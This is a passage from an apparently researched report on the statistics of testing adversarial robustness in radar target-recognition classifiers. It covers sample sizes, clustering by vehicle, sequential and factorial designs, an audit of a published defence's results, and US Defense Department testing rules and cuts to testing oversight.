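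A zero-failure test sets a stricter condition, that the model must classify every image correctly. If its true accuracy is only $p_0$, it gets all *n* right with probability $p_0^n$. Keeping that probability to 5% or less requires

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p_0},$$

which is 29 images to demonstrate an accuracy of 90%, 59 for 95% and 299 for 99%. Dividing 3 by the allowed error rate gives nearly the same numbers.

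These tests are small because they are very hard to pass. A model with a true accuracy of 95% has only a 23% chance of getting 29 images right in a row, so it would usually fail to demonstrate 90%. Allowing errors helps a little:

| Errors allowed | Images needed to demonstrate 90% | Chance that a 95% model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |

The tester has to choose the row beforehand. If a tester who sees one error in 29 images then collects 17 more to try to pass under the second row, a model with a true accuracy of 90% has a 7.2% chance of passing overall, instead of 5%. Most defended radar classifiers make too many errors under attack for these tests to be useful. Zero-failure tests are better suited to clean accuracy, or to one easy vehicle type.

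### Beating a threshold

A buyer may want evidence that robust accuracy exceeds some threshold $p_0$. If the tester expects a true accuracy of $p_1$, the test needs

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

independent images. The multiplier 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm on one side, and 0.842 to 80% power. Showing that accuracy exceeds 80% when it is truly 85% takes about 368 images. The model then has to score at least 83.4%, because lower scores are too easy to reach by luck with a true accuracy of 80%.

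With 100 images, the same model would pass only about one time in three, so a failure would be weak evidence against it. Small margins also require many images. If the model's true accuracy were 82%, showing that it exceeds 80% would take about 2,400 images, nearly all of the standard MSTAR test set.

### Comparing two models

For two models tested on separate sets of images, a two-sided test with 80% power needs

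$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.842)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

images per model. Detecting a 3-point difference near 75% takes about 3,270 for each, or 6,540 in all.

If both models classify the same images, the requirement depends on *D*, the share of discordant images. For a true difference of *d*,

$$n=\frac{\bigl(1.96\sqrt{D}+0.842\sqrt{D-d^2}\bigr)^2}{d^2}.$$

This is the sample size for McNemar's test. For a 3-point difference:

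| Discordant share | Images needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 434 |
| 10% | 870 |
| 15% | 1,306 |
| 37.5% (unrelated mistakes) | 3,268 |

A tester can estimate *D* by running both models on any similar images, including old ones. The formula also gives the chance that a published comparison would detect a true difference of a given size. *ARMOR* measured a loss of 1.65 points from pruning on 2,425 chips. If 15% of chips were discordant, a true loss of that size would be statistically significant in only about 55% of such tests, even if the chips were independent. Reaching 80% power would take about 4,300 chips.

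When the aim is to show that a compressed model is *not* meaningfully worse, Hong and colleagues give a formula for the non-inferiority test. For plain accuracy and two equally good models, it reduces to

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2D}{\Delta^2},$$

where Δ is the largest acceptable loss. With 10% discordant images, a margin of 3 points requires about 690 images and a margin of 2 points about 1,550.

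### Converting images into vehicles

All of these numbers apply only if the images are independent. For several images of the same vehicle, dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent images. With an intraclass correlation *r* of 0.05, 400 images of one vehicle are equivalent to about 19 independent images, while the same total spread evenly over 20 vehicles is equivalent to about 205.

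For *k* vehicles with *m* images each, the effective sample size can be written as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)r}=\frac{k}{r+(1-r)/m}.$$

As *m* grows, $(1-r)/m$ shrinks towards zero and the effective number of images approaches its ceiling of *k/r*. With ten vehicles and *r* = 0.05, the ceiling is 200 images, so the margin of error on a score of 80% cannot fall below about ±5.5 points.

Medical researchers meet the same limit when they assign whole hospitals or clinics to a treatment. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, point out that a trial with a fixed number of clusters has a maximum achievable power, so some trials are infeasible however many patients each cluster contributes. Solving the formula for *k* gives the number of vehicles:

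$$k=n_{\text{eff}}\left(r+\frac{1-r}{m}\right).$$

The smallest possible number is therefore the independent sample size multiplied by *r*, rounded up. *A multicomponent family support intervention in intensive care units*, the plan for a hospital trial, uses this rule. The trial would have needed 139 people per group if their outcomes were independent. Its planners assumed a correlation of 0.03, so each group needed at least five hospital units. Raising the number to eight let them plan for about 47 people per unit instead of an unlimited number.

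The next table applies the formula to radar images, with 50 images of each vehicle. In the last row, *r* is the correlation between the two models' paired differences, which may be lower than the correlation between one model's results.

| Aim | Independent images | Vehicles, *r* = 0.01 | Vehicles, *r* = 0.05 | Fewest possible vehicles, *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, within 5 points | 246 | 8 | 17 | 13 |
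| Exceed 80% if truly 85% | 368 | 11 | 26 | 19 |
| Detect a 3-point difference, 10% discordant | 870 | 26 | 61 | 44 |
| 80%, within 2 points | 1,537 | 46 | 107 | 77 |

If the first row applies to each vehicle type separately, a tester needs 17 vehicles of every type. The public MSTAR release has only eleven T72s and fewer vehicles of every other type.

Small plans also need the *t* multiplier in place of 1.96, which raises the 17 vehicles to 20. In a similar example, *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* calls for 13 clusters to estimate a proportion of 50% to within 10 points, with clusters of 100 and a correlation of 0.10. The normal multiplier of 1.96 would give 11.

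In a zero-failure test, it is safer to count vehicles than images. If the model is correct on one randomly chosen view of each of 29 randomly chosen vehicles, the test shows at least 90% accuracy with 95% confidence, however strongly views of the same vehicle are correlated. Correct results on 29 views of one tank support that claim only for that tank, and only if the views are independent.

### Balancing images, vehicles and sites

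The best number of images per vehicle depends on what each costs. If adding a vehicle costs $c_v$ and each image of it costs $c_i$, the total is $k(c_v+mc_i)$. The cheapest way to reach a given precision is to take

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c_v}{c_i}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}}$$

images of each vehicle. Suppose that obtaining and placing another vehicle costs as much as 100 images. Then the best number is about 44 images per vehicle with *r* = 0.05, and about 99 with *r* = 0.01. The standard MSTAR test averages 242. That would be economical only if vehicles were very expensive compared with images, which is plausible for a foreign tank, since a radar already flying around it can take another image for almost nothing. But the low price of those images doesn't raise the ceiling of *k/r*.

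Catlin calculated that views from MSTAR's radar, which has a frequency of 10 gigahertz and a resolution of one foot, must be about three degrees apart to use separate radar data. One circle around a vehicle therefore provides at most 120 independent images per depression angle. Even when the measurements are independent, the model's results on one vehicle can be correlated.

The same calculation applies to sites. Suppose that the true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points between sites and that the claim covers new sites. Even with unlimited vehicles and images at each site, estimating the average to within 5 points takes four sites, because $(1.96\times5/5)^2$ is 3.8. If the tester has to estimate the spread from the test itself, the *t* multiplier raises the number to seven. Few military collections have close to that many sites. A tester with two sites should still put the same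 vehicles at both, which at least shows how much each vehicle's score changes between them.

### How wrong the pilot can be

Every conversion into vehicles depends on *r*, which the tester does not know in advance. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* calculates how much power a trial loses when *r* is guessed wrongly. In a trial designed for 80% power with a correlation of 0.005, a true correlation of 0.01 reduces the power to 70.8% if there are five clusters per group, but only to 77.7% if there are 20. A trial with fewer clusters needs larger ones, and cluster size multiplies any error in *r*. Using more vehicles with fewer images of each therefore also makes the plan less sensitive to an inaccurate pilot estimate of *r*.

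Hong and colleagues checked their sample-size formulas by simulation. They generated clusters of 100 results and tested whether a model's F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases it finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, exceeded 80%. Their settings imply a true score of about 82%. For 80% power, the formula gave 71 clusters, or 7,100 results, and the test showed that the score exceeded 80% in 80.2% of 1,000 simulations. Power was 71.2% with 57 clusters and 90.3% with 98. Showing with 80% power that one model was at most 1 point worse than another required 72 clusters.

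The formula worked well, but the simulation favoured it in two ways. First, the variance came from a pilot with 2,000 clusters, which no real tester would have. Hong and colleagues say they used so many only to get stable reference values. Second, the clusters differed only in how common positive cases were, and the model was equally likely to recognise a positive case in each cluster. Vehicles that differ in how easily an attack fools the model would require a larger sample. With *r* = 0.05 and 100 images per vehicle, showing that an accuracy of 82% exceeds 80% would take about 144 vehicles.

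For their phone-sensor data, they calculated from a pilot on three people that testing 23 people would give 90% power to show that the model's score exceeded 75.5%. The final test, on 25 people, failed to show this. The standard error was about twice the pilot estimate, and the score was 1.2 points lower. With the final test's figures, the same formula gives about 240 people, ten times the original plan.

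A pilot on ten vehicles would be better, but the true standard deviation between vehicles could still plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Since the number of vehicles needed grows with the square of that standard deviation, the plan could include only a third of the vehicles needed. Repeating the calculation with a larger *r* is sensible. In the first row of the table, doubling *r* from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the requirement from 17 vehicles to about 29.

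### Stopping early

The formulas so far set the test size in advance, based on a difference that the tester has to guess. A sequential test checks the results as they arrive and stops once they are clear enough. Stopping early is attractive in robustness testing because a strong attack can take thousands of steps per image.

Recalculating an ordinary *p*-value after each batch raises the risk of a false alarm, because every look is another chance for one. Five equally spaced looks at the 5% level raise the overall risk to about 14%. Abraham Wald's sequential tests, from the 1940s, use limits chosen so that continuous checking doesn't inflate this risk.

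Catlin applied Wald's test for two proportions to the Air Force's competing recognition systems. As in McNemar's test, only discordant images count, and each one gives a point to the system that was right. If the two systems are to have equal chances and the tester accepts a risk α of choosing the worse one, the test stops when one system leads by

$$L=\frac{\ln\bigl[(1-\alpha)/\alpha\bigr]}{\ln u},\qquad u=\frac{p_2(1-p_1)}{p_1(1-p_2)}.$$

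Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are two accuracies just far enough apart to matter. Wright Laboratory wanted to detect a difference of 3 percentage points near an accuracy of 70%, so $p_1$ is 68.5% and $p_2$ is 71.5%. Then *u* is about 1.15, and with α = 5% the required lead is 21 images.

With each image, the better system's lead grows on average by the true difference in accuracy. If that difference is 3 points, the test takes about 620 images. If the systems are equally good, it takes about 1,010, because the lead rises and falls by chance until it reaches 21.

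On real results for two versions of the system, the sequential test needed 290 images on average. Catlin compares this with 1,502 for a fixed-size selection method and about 1,800 for a confidence interval. This comparison overstates the sequential test's advantage. A lead of 21 after 290 images means that the two versions differed by about 7 points, and by Catlin's own figures a confidence interval sized for a 7-point difference takes only 327 images. (Even 1,800 images give an interval of 3 points either way, which would miss a true 3-point difference about half the time.) The sequential test's real advantage is that nobody had to know the size of the difference beforehand.

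The number of images needed also varied, from 111 to 550 across 500 random orderings of the same 962 images. With four systems and fewer than 300 images each, the test almost never reached a conclusion. On simulated data with no limit on the number of images, the four-system comparisons took about 860 to 1,160 images on average, but one run took 5,269. Catlin recommends setting a maximum and switching to the fixed-size method if the test reaches it. Switching gives the tester a second chance to choose wrongly, so two methods with a 5% risk each can have a combined risk of up to 10%.

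Wald's sequential test for a single proportion suits the earlier threshold problem. For an 80% threshold and an expected accuracy of 85%, the fixed-size test needed 368 images. With the same error rates, the sequential test stops after about 230 images on average if the true accuracy is 85%, and after about 150 if it is 80%.

*System comparison procedures for automatic target recognition systems* (Catlin, Bauer and colleagues, 1999), the journal version of the work, recommends sequential testing particularly when data are expensive. If the image chips already exist, sequential testing saves computing time but no flights. Correlated images also remain a problem. Most vehicle types in Catlin's data had one physical example, and a lead of 21 built up on a single tank is weak evidence about the next tank. A tester should at least draw images from all vehicles in random order and treat the result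 as a comparison on those vehicles only.

### Testing several conditions at once

A claim may cover several conditions, such as camouflage, a turned turret or a stronger attack, and testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Higdon (2001) reports in *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, another Air Force thesis, that a common practice was to start from a baseline and change one factor at a time. With three factors, that means testing four conditions, none of which combines camouflage with a turned turret.

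A factorial design tests all combinations of settings. If camouflage is one of three factors with two settings each, there are eight conditions, half with camouflage and half without. If the factors do not affect one another, this design also halves the variance of each estimated effect compared with changing one factor at a time, for the same total number of images. This is because each comparison has half of the images on each side instead of a quarter. With seven factors, the variance is a quarter as large.

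Seven factors make 128 combinations, and Higdon suggests testing a well-chosen 16 of them. This works if complicated interactions are negligible. Higdon also writes that the 16 conditions reveal all the interactions between pairs of factors, but they cannot give each interaction its own estimate, because there are 21 pairs and 16 averages can separate at most 15 effects.

Higdon had no new radar data and compared the designs on simulated results. The one-at-a-time method's accuracy estimates were off by about 10 points on average across the eight conditions. The full factorial design roughly halved that error but used twice as many images. The half-sized factorial design, which tested four conditions like the one-at-a-time method, was not significantly better than that method. Much of the full design's gain may therefore have come from using more images and observing every condition directly.

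In a robustness test with few vehicles, if one tank appears only with camouflage and another only without it, the difference in accuracy between them combines the effects of the tank and the camouflage. Imaging each vehicle with and without camouflage separates these effects without requiring more vehicles, although the number of vehicles still limits how far the result generalises.

### When the vehicles do not exist

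A laboratory that needs 17 vehicles of a type, according to the calculation, can often get only one or none. It can proceed in a few ways, but each relies on assumptions that it can't test with the images.

One option is to borrow strength from other vehicle types with a hierarchical model of types instead of individual vehicles. In a simple version, the estimate for type *c* is a weighted average of its own score and the average of all types:

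$$\text{estimate}_c=w\hat p_c+(1-w)\bar p,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_c^2}.$$

τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy between types, and $s_c$ is the standard error of the type's own score. Suppose that a rare type scores 60% on 20 independent images, the average of the other types is 80%, and τ is 5 points. With a standard error of about 9 points, the rare type's own score gets a weight of 0.24, so the estimate is 75%, with an uncertainty of about 9 points either way instead of 18. If all 20 images show one vehicle, the standard error is larger and the weight smaller still.

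The model assumes that, before the test, nothing marked the rare type as likely to be easier or harder than the others. That is doubtful for a tank that is rare because it is new and has unfamiliar armour. Its score of 60% might reflect a real weakness, and pooling would pull the estimate back toward the average. For a type with no images, the only available prediction is the average of the other types. With nine other types whose accuracies are well measured and have a standard deviation of 5 points, that prediction is 80%, with an uncertainty of about 12 points either way. The uncertainty is larger still if individual vehicles of the missing type differ.

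Testers can also use prior data, such as simulated images, scale models or an older test of the same system. A Bayesian interval can include these data but give them less weight than the new results. For example, if the model classified 80 of 100 simulated images correctly under attack and the tester counts each as a quarter of a real image, they add 20 correct and 5 incorrect results. If the model then classifies 14 of 20 real images correctly, the real images alone give an interval from about 48% to 85% with a uniform prior. Adding the simulated images narrows it to between 61% and 86%. The choice of weight is a judgement, and if simulated vehicles are systematically easier, the narrower interval will be too high. The tester should therefore choose the weight before seeing the real results and show the interval with and without the prior data.

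A tester with only one tank can avoid borrowing data by narrowing the claim to robust accuracy on new views of that tank on the same ground, measured using clusters of neighbouring angles. Two hundred images may be enough for a useful estimate, but it won't answer the buyer's original question. In *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Dudgeon (1998) warned that running recognition software over large data sets may give no insight into situations missing from the test data. Dudgeon recommended developing performance models to help fill these gaps. Such models also depend on assumptions about how vehicles and backgrounds vary, and Dudgeon noted that the usual simplifications are not always accurate enough.

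The last option is to report the question as unresolved. Suppose a model's robust accuracy is 85%, 78% and 71% on three tanks of one type, each measured on hundreds of images. The average is 78%, and the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 95%. If the requirement is 75%, the test doesn't show whether the model meets it. The tester can still report that, if the spread between tanks stayed the same, testing ten tanks would narrow the interval to about 5 points either way, while a thousand more images of the same three would barely change it.

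## Judging a robustness claim before a research or buying decision

*Definitions and Performance Measures*, a chapter of a textbook on target recognition, treats ATR software as a product with buyers and sellers. Sellers describe it as favourably as they can, so the buyer has to arrange independent tests. A research manager choosing a defence to build on is in much the same position. Both need to set a rule for turning a score into a decision before they see the score.

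### Pass rules and the two risks

Suppose the requirement is a robust accuracy of 80% and the buyer has 50 independent chips to attack. The obvious rule is to accept any system that gets at least 40 of them right. A system with true robust accuracy *p* then passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{k=40}^{50}\binom{50}{k}p^k(1-p)^{50-k}.$$

A more cautious buyer might accept only systems whose one-sided 95% lower limit is at least 80%. That requires 45 correct answers on 50 chips (90%), or 416 on 500 chips.

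| True robust accuracy | Passes with 40 of 50 | Passes with 45 of 50 | Passes with 416 of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 26% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 58% | 5% | 4% |
| 85% | 88% | 22% | 88% |
| 90% | 99% | 62% | over 99.9% |

The buyer's risk is the chance of accepting a system that falls short of the requirement. Under the first rule, a system with a true accuracy of 75% passes about a quarter of the time, and one just below 80% passes more than half the time. The supplier's risk is the chance that a system that meets the requirement fails. Under the cautious rule, a system with a true accuracy of 85% fails 78% of the time, although it exceeds the requirement by five points. A system would need a true accuracy of about 92% to have a four-in-five chance of passing under this rule.

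Moving the pass mark lowers one risk but raises the other, because 50 chips are too few to reliably distinguish 80% accuracy from 85%. Reducing both risks requires more independent images, as the sample-size formulas show.

The better rule depends on how much harm comes from buying a bad system and how much from rejecting a good one. Suppose half the systems on offer have a true accuracy of 75% and half have 85%. With a pass mark of 40 out of 50, 77% of the systems that pass are good ones. With a pass mark of 45, the share rises to 97%, but 44% of the systems that fail are also good, so the buyer learns very little from a failure. The stricter rule does less harm overall only if buying a bad system is at least 2.6 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. That is surely true of a weapon that relies on the software to tell a tank from a truck, but it may not be true of a sorting tool that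 analysts check.

Repeat attempts and correlation between chips of the same vehicle can both make a pass rule too lenient. If a supplier whose system has a true accuracy of 75% may take the 40-of-50 test three times, each time on new chips, it has a 60% chance of passing at least once. If the 500 chips show ten vehicles with an intraclass correlation of 0.05, a system with a true accuracy of exactly 80% reaches 416 correct answers about 18% of the time, compared with 4% if the chips were independent. Raising the pass mark to about 428 would bring that rate back to 5%, but a system with a true accuracy of 85% would then fail more than half the time.

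### Auditing a published claim

Most readers of a robustness claim have no test results of their own and must rely on a published table. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* is a good example because its gains are among the largest reported on MSTAR. Its defence passes each attacked chip to a generative network, which redraws the vehicle as it might appear to the radar from other angles. The classifier labels each redrawn chip, and the defence outputs the most common label. Under the strongest PGD attack in the study, the classifier scores 0.00% without the defence and 94.18% with ten redrawn views.

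A reader can first check whether the reported percentages are possible for the stated test set. The text gives a test set of 500 chips, 50 for each of ten classes. With 500 chips, every score must be a multiple of 0.2 points, so 94.18% is impossible because it would require 470.9 correct chips. With 550 chips, it corresponds to 518 correct. The undefended classifier's clean accuracy of 90.00% would be 495 out of 550. All eleven of its nonzero scores under attack correspond to whole numbers of chips out of 495, and only one of them, 18.18%, also corresponds to a whole number out of 550.

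| Score in the table | Reported | Chips that fit |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 90.00% | 495 of 550 |
| No defence, weakest single-step attack | 57.58% | 285 of 495 |
| No defence, three simulated reflectors | 30.51% | 151 of 495 |
| Faint random noise as the defence, same reflectors | 27.64% | 152 of 550 |
| Ten redrawn views, strongest PGD attack | 94.18% | 518 of 550 |

A percentage reported to two decimals has only about a 5% chance of matching a whole number of chips out of a given total near 500, so eleven matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Most likely, the test set had 550 chips, and the undefended scores count only the 495 that the classifier got right before the attack.

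The scores for the two defences, redrawn views and random noise, fit a test set of 550 chips slightly less well. Of 78 values, 73 fit if some were rounded and others cut off after two decimals. Four of the other five would fit if their last two digits were swapped, or if they were averages over two runs. The fifth, 24.06%, fits neither explanation. All of this is inferred from the printed numbers. The table doesn't show where the extra 50 chips came from, though eleven classes of 50 or ten classes of 55 would give 550.

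The mismatch in denominators hardly affects the main claim. Robust accuracy divides by all chips, so the undefended scores should be a tenth lower than reported. Correcting 57.58% to 51.8% makes the defence look slightly better. But the mismatch distorts smaller comparisons. Against three reflectors of one type, the model classifies 151 chips correctly without faint random noise and 152 with it, yet the table reports accuracies of 30.51% and 27.64%, an apparent drop of almost three points.

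Sampling error is not the main worry either. If the chips are independent, the Wilson interval for 518 correct out of 550 runs from 91.9% to 95.8%, and the upper limit for 0 out of 495 is 0.8%. Clustering would widen the first interval but could not explain a 94-point gain. Even if each of ten vehicles counted as one image, going from none correct to nine correct would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

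The study's claim that redrawing also improves *clean* accuracy holds up too, although the gain is much smaller, from 90.00% to 94.72%, or 26 chips. The undefended classifier made 55 errors and the defended one 29, so at most 84 chips can be discordant, and McNemar's *z* is at least 2.8 if the chips are independent. Very faint random noise did better still, at 99.45%, which the text doesn't discuss. It is unusual for noise to correct 52 of a classifier's 55 errors. Perhaps the classifier or the image processing differed between the two columns, in which case the undefended score is not a reliable baseline for the rest of the table.

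The serious doubt concerns the attack. Each attack in *Semantic Smoothing* targets the bare classifier, and the defence then processes the result. The scores suggest that these attacks barely affect the full system:

| PGD budget | No defence | Ten redrawn views |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.00% | 94.72% |
| 0.001 | 44.04% | 95.45% |
| 0.002 | 7.07% | 94.18% |
| 0.005 | 0.00% | 94.18% |

The defended system did slightly better under the weakest attack than under none, and with a budget five times larger it classified only seven fewer chips correctly. According to Carlini and colleagues, a larger budget should lower accuracy, and accuracy that stays flat is a sign that the attack isn't working properly. The budgets are also small. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the largest is about a sixth of the 8/255 used in *ARMOR* and *FACTUAL*. Simulated reflectors lowered accuracy more, to 85.63%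 at worst, so the share of chips classified correctly under every attack in the table can't be higher than that.

An opponent who knew about the defence would include the redrawing network when calculating the attack, and look for a change that still misleads the classifier in most of the new views. Nobody has shown how well this would work. The study lists such adaptive attacks and the robustness of the redrawing network as future work. Until someone runs these attacks, 94% is an upper bound on worst-case robust accuracy, and there is no useful lower bound.

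That is a reason for a research manager to fund a test with the missing attack, which needs computing time and a few hundred existing chips but no new radar flights. A buyer should not count the 94% towards a requirement. Neither the manager nor the buyer should collect more chips as the next step.

### The Air Force system that was confidently wrong

A failed US Air Force test shows the opposite problem, in which the images were at fault rather than the attack. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described the test in 2021, and Defense One reported it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target-recognition program had been trained on data from one sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor that looked almost straight down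 at several missiles. Simpson put its accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent", although its confidence in its answers was 90%.

Small numbers cannot explain the result, although commentators often cite the case as a warning about small data sets. Simpson did not say how many images the test used. Suppose it was only 20, with five correct. The Wilson interval would run from 11% to 47%, still far below 90%. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the case does not show how much each contributed. Simpson blamed the training data. More test images from the first sensor would have narrowed the interval for accuracy on that sensor, but they would not have measured accuracy on the second.

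The 90% is the program's own confidence score for its answers. No tester had measured it as an accuracy, and it is unrelated to the 95% in a 95% confidence interval. A model can give high confidence scores on images unlike any it has seen, so a buyer cannot rely on those scores to warn of unfamiliar conditions.

There was no attacker in this test. An attack could only have lowered the 25% further.

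Air Force Times blurred the details in 2026 when it wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions". Simpson had described a test with a different sensor. The same article gives figures for Maven, the Pentagon's main system for finding targets in imagery. Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, so the 60% average is of little use to a commander who has to make a decision in those conditions.

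### What US rules require

The most specific US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024. It covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works when its users operate it under realistic conditions, and live fire testing, which measures how well the system survives attack and how lethal it is. The manual focuses on supervised learning, which is used to train nearly all ATR classifiers, and excludes generative AI.

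The manual lets developers see one test set but requires testers to keep a separate, independent set that shares no item with the data used for training or development. The testers' set must represent operations and include examples unlike the training data. MSTAR's 15° test chips share no image with its 17° training chips, but they show the same vehicles on the same ground. The rule against shared items would not by itself catch this weakness, though the requirement for unfamiliar examples might. The manual also suggests measuring how similar the test and training sets are, which would reveal it directly.

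The manual requires live fire tests of AI-enabled systems to include evasion, its term for deliberate attempts to deceive the system, and data poisoning, in which an opponent tampers with training or test data. But it sets no perturbation budget and does not specify how much the attacker should know about the defence. A seven-step PGD attack on the bare classifier and a month of work by a team with full access could therefore both count as evasion tests.

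It also sets no confidence level, number of images or pass mark, though it mentions building up the independent test set until it covers the operating conditions "with statistical significance". Its parent document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), calls for "appropriate statistical analysis" before production or fielding decisions, but its rules on analysis and reporting let testers choose the method. A single confidence level for every system would make little sense, because the consequences of a mistake differ so much between a sorting tool and a weapon. But without one, each programme has to choose its own buyer's risk, and a programme under pressure can avoid doing so.

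According to training slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks show how. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development. It warns that AI models are sensitive to small changes in input and depend on their training data in complicated ways, which makes it harder to generalise from particular tests. Its remedies include involving testers from the start of development and using formal methods, such as the certificates discussed earlier, to prove properties of a system mathematically.

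These documents still appear to be in force. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, with entries up to April 2026, lists no replacement for the instruction. However, the number of people available to enforce the documents has changed, and so has the ease of avoiding their requirements.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff by more than half. He thought the office was slowing the delivery of the best systems to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.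 *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that, as of February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes.

The January 2026 AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, put even more emphasis on speed. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board is to eliminate. The board can waive any requirement not set by statute. The manual's detailed rules on evasion tests and withheld data are department policy, so the board could presumably waive many of them.

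A presidential memorandum in June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars, which includes AI being "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the memorandum named no office to do the work and provided no money for it. The Pentagon office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

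Outsiders can also check less than before. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the operational test office had removed all its public reports from its website by August 2026. Without published results, outsiders can't do the kind of audit that is possible with a published table of radar results.

### Fielding on thin evidence

Some officials would say this asks too much of testing. Hegseth, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, described delays from testing and similar requirements as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Stanley (2026) testified to the House Armed Services Committee in May that Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began in February, was proof of AI's power in war. Stanley said the question is no longer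 whether AI works but how to extend it to three million users.

There is a good argument against waiting for more test data. Troops go on using whatever they have now, and some evidence is only available from use. No laboratory can image a new opponent's tanks at seven sites, but a fielded radar may image more of them in a month than a test programme could in years. For urgent needs, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* allows systems that must reach troops within two years to follow a shorter path, with a planned assessment after deployment. The DoD manual on AI likewise calls for a monitoring plan, early detection of changes in the incoming data, and support for returning to an earlier version if performance drops.

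How much evidence a decision needs depends partly on the alternative. If a system gets 40 of 50 attacked chips right, the 95% confidence interval for its true robust accuracy is about 67% to 89%. Even the bottom of that range is an improvement if the troops' present method gets 60% right under the same conditions. But if the alternative is analysts who get 84% right, the test is too small to show whether the system would help or do harm.

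Monitoring, however, depends on someone checking whether the system's identifications were right. Suppose a system's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% in service. With the usual error rates, detecting the drop takes about 29 checked identifications. If analysts can check only one identification in ten, the system will have made about 290 by then, roughly 115 of them wrong. The identifications that are hardest to check, such as that of a vehicle destroyed in a strike, may also matter most. The Air Force test showed that the system's own confidence can't replace these checks.

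Monitoring is weaker still against a deliberate attack. Weather and terrain show up in the data on their own, but an opponent can keep a working attack secret until it is most useful. Months of good results before then are evidence only of clean accuracy. Ordinary service cannot replace a test by people trying hard to break the system, so that test has to come first.

Combat experience has the same limits as any single collection campaign. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives against unhidden targets, and Iran's fixed installations may be targets of that kind. If so, success in Iran would be weak evidence of how well the targeting would work against an army that hides its vehicles, even if the count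 included thousands of targets.

Kane and Chaudhry support much of the push for speed and call the removal of old barriers necessary. But they object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it deploys, and that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose because operators stop using systems when nobody has worked out how they fail. They are writing mainly about generative models, which change constantly. An ATR classifier usually stays fixed between updates, so test results stay valid for longer and a proper test before fielding is more worthwhile.

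The reasonable compromise is to give a classifier only the role its test evidence supports. A classifier that has had little testing can rank images for analysts, who will catch many of its errors and whose corrections provide the confirmed labels needed to monitor it. To choose targets without a human check, it would have to meet the cautious pass rule in tests that include several vehicles of each type and an attack designed for its defence. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Air Force Times leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

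### What a report should state

*DoD Instruction 5000.98* requires test reports to record the test conditions, the way testers collected the data, and the limitations of the test. For robust accuracy on a small set of military images, a reader needs at least the following:

- the number of chips, physical vehicles, sites and collection campaigns, with serial numbers where they exist;
- the number of chips correct before the attack, the number correct both before and after it, and the denominator of every percentage;
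- what the training and test sets share, including vehicles, ground and viewing angles, and the score with the vehicle blanked out;
- the attack, its budget, steps and restarts, and whether the attacker knew the defence;
- a 95% interval, the clusters behind it, and the population it describes;
- for a comparison, the number of discordant chips and how many models or settings the developers tried on the same test set;
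- the pass rule, the date on which the tester fixed it, and the chance that a system just below the requirement would pass;
- the conditions that the intended use involves and the test did not cover.
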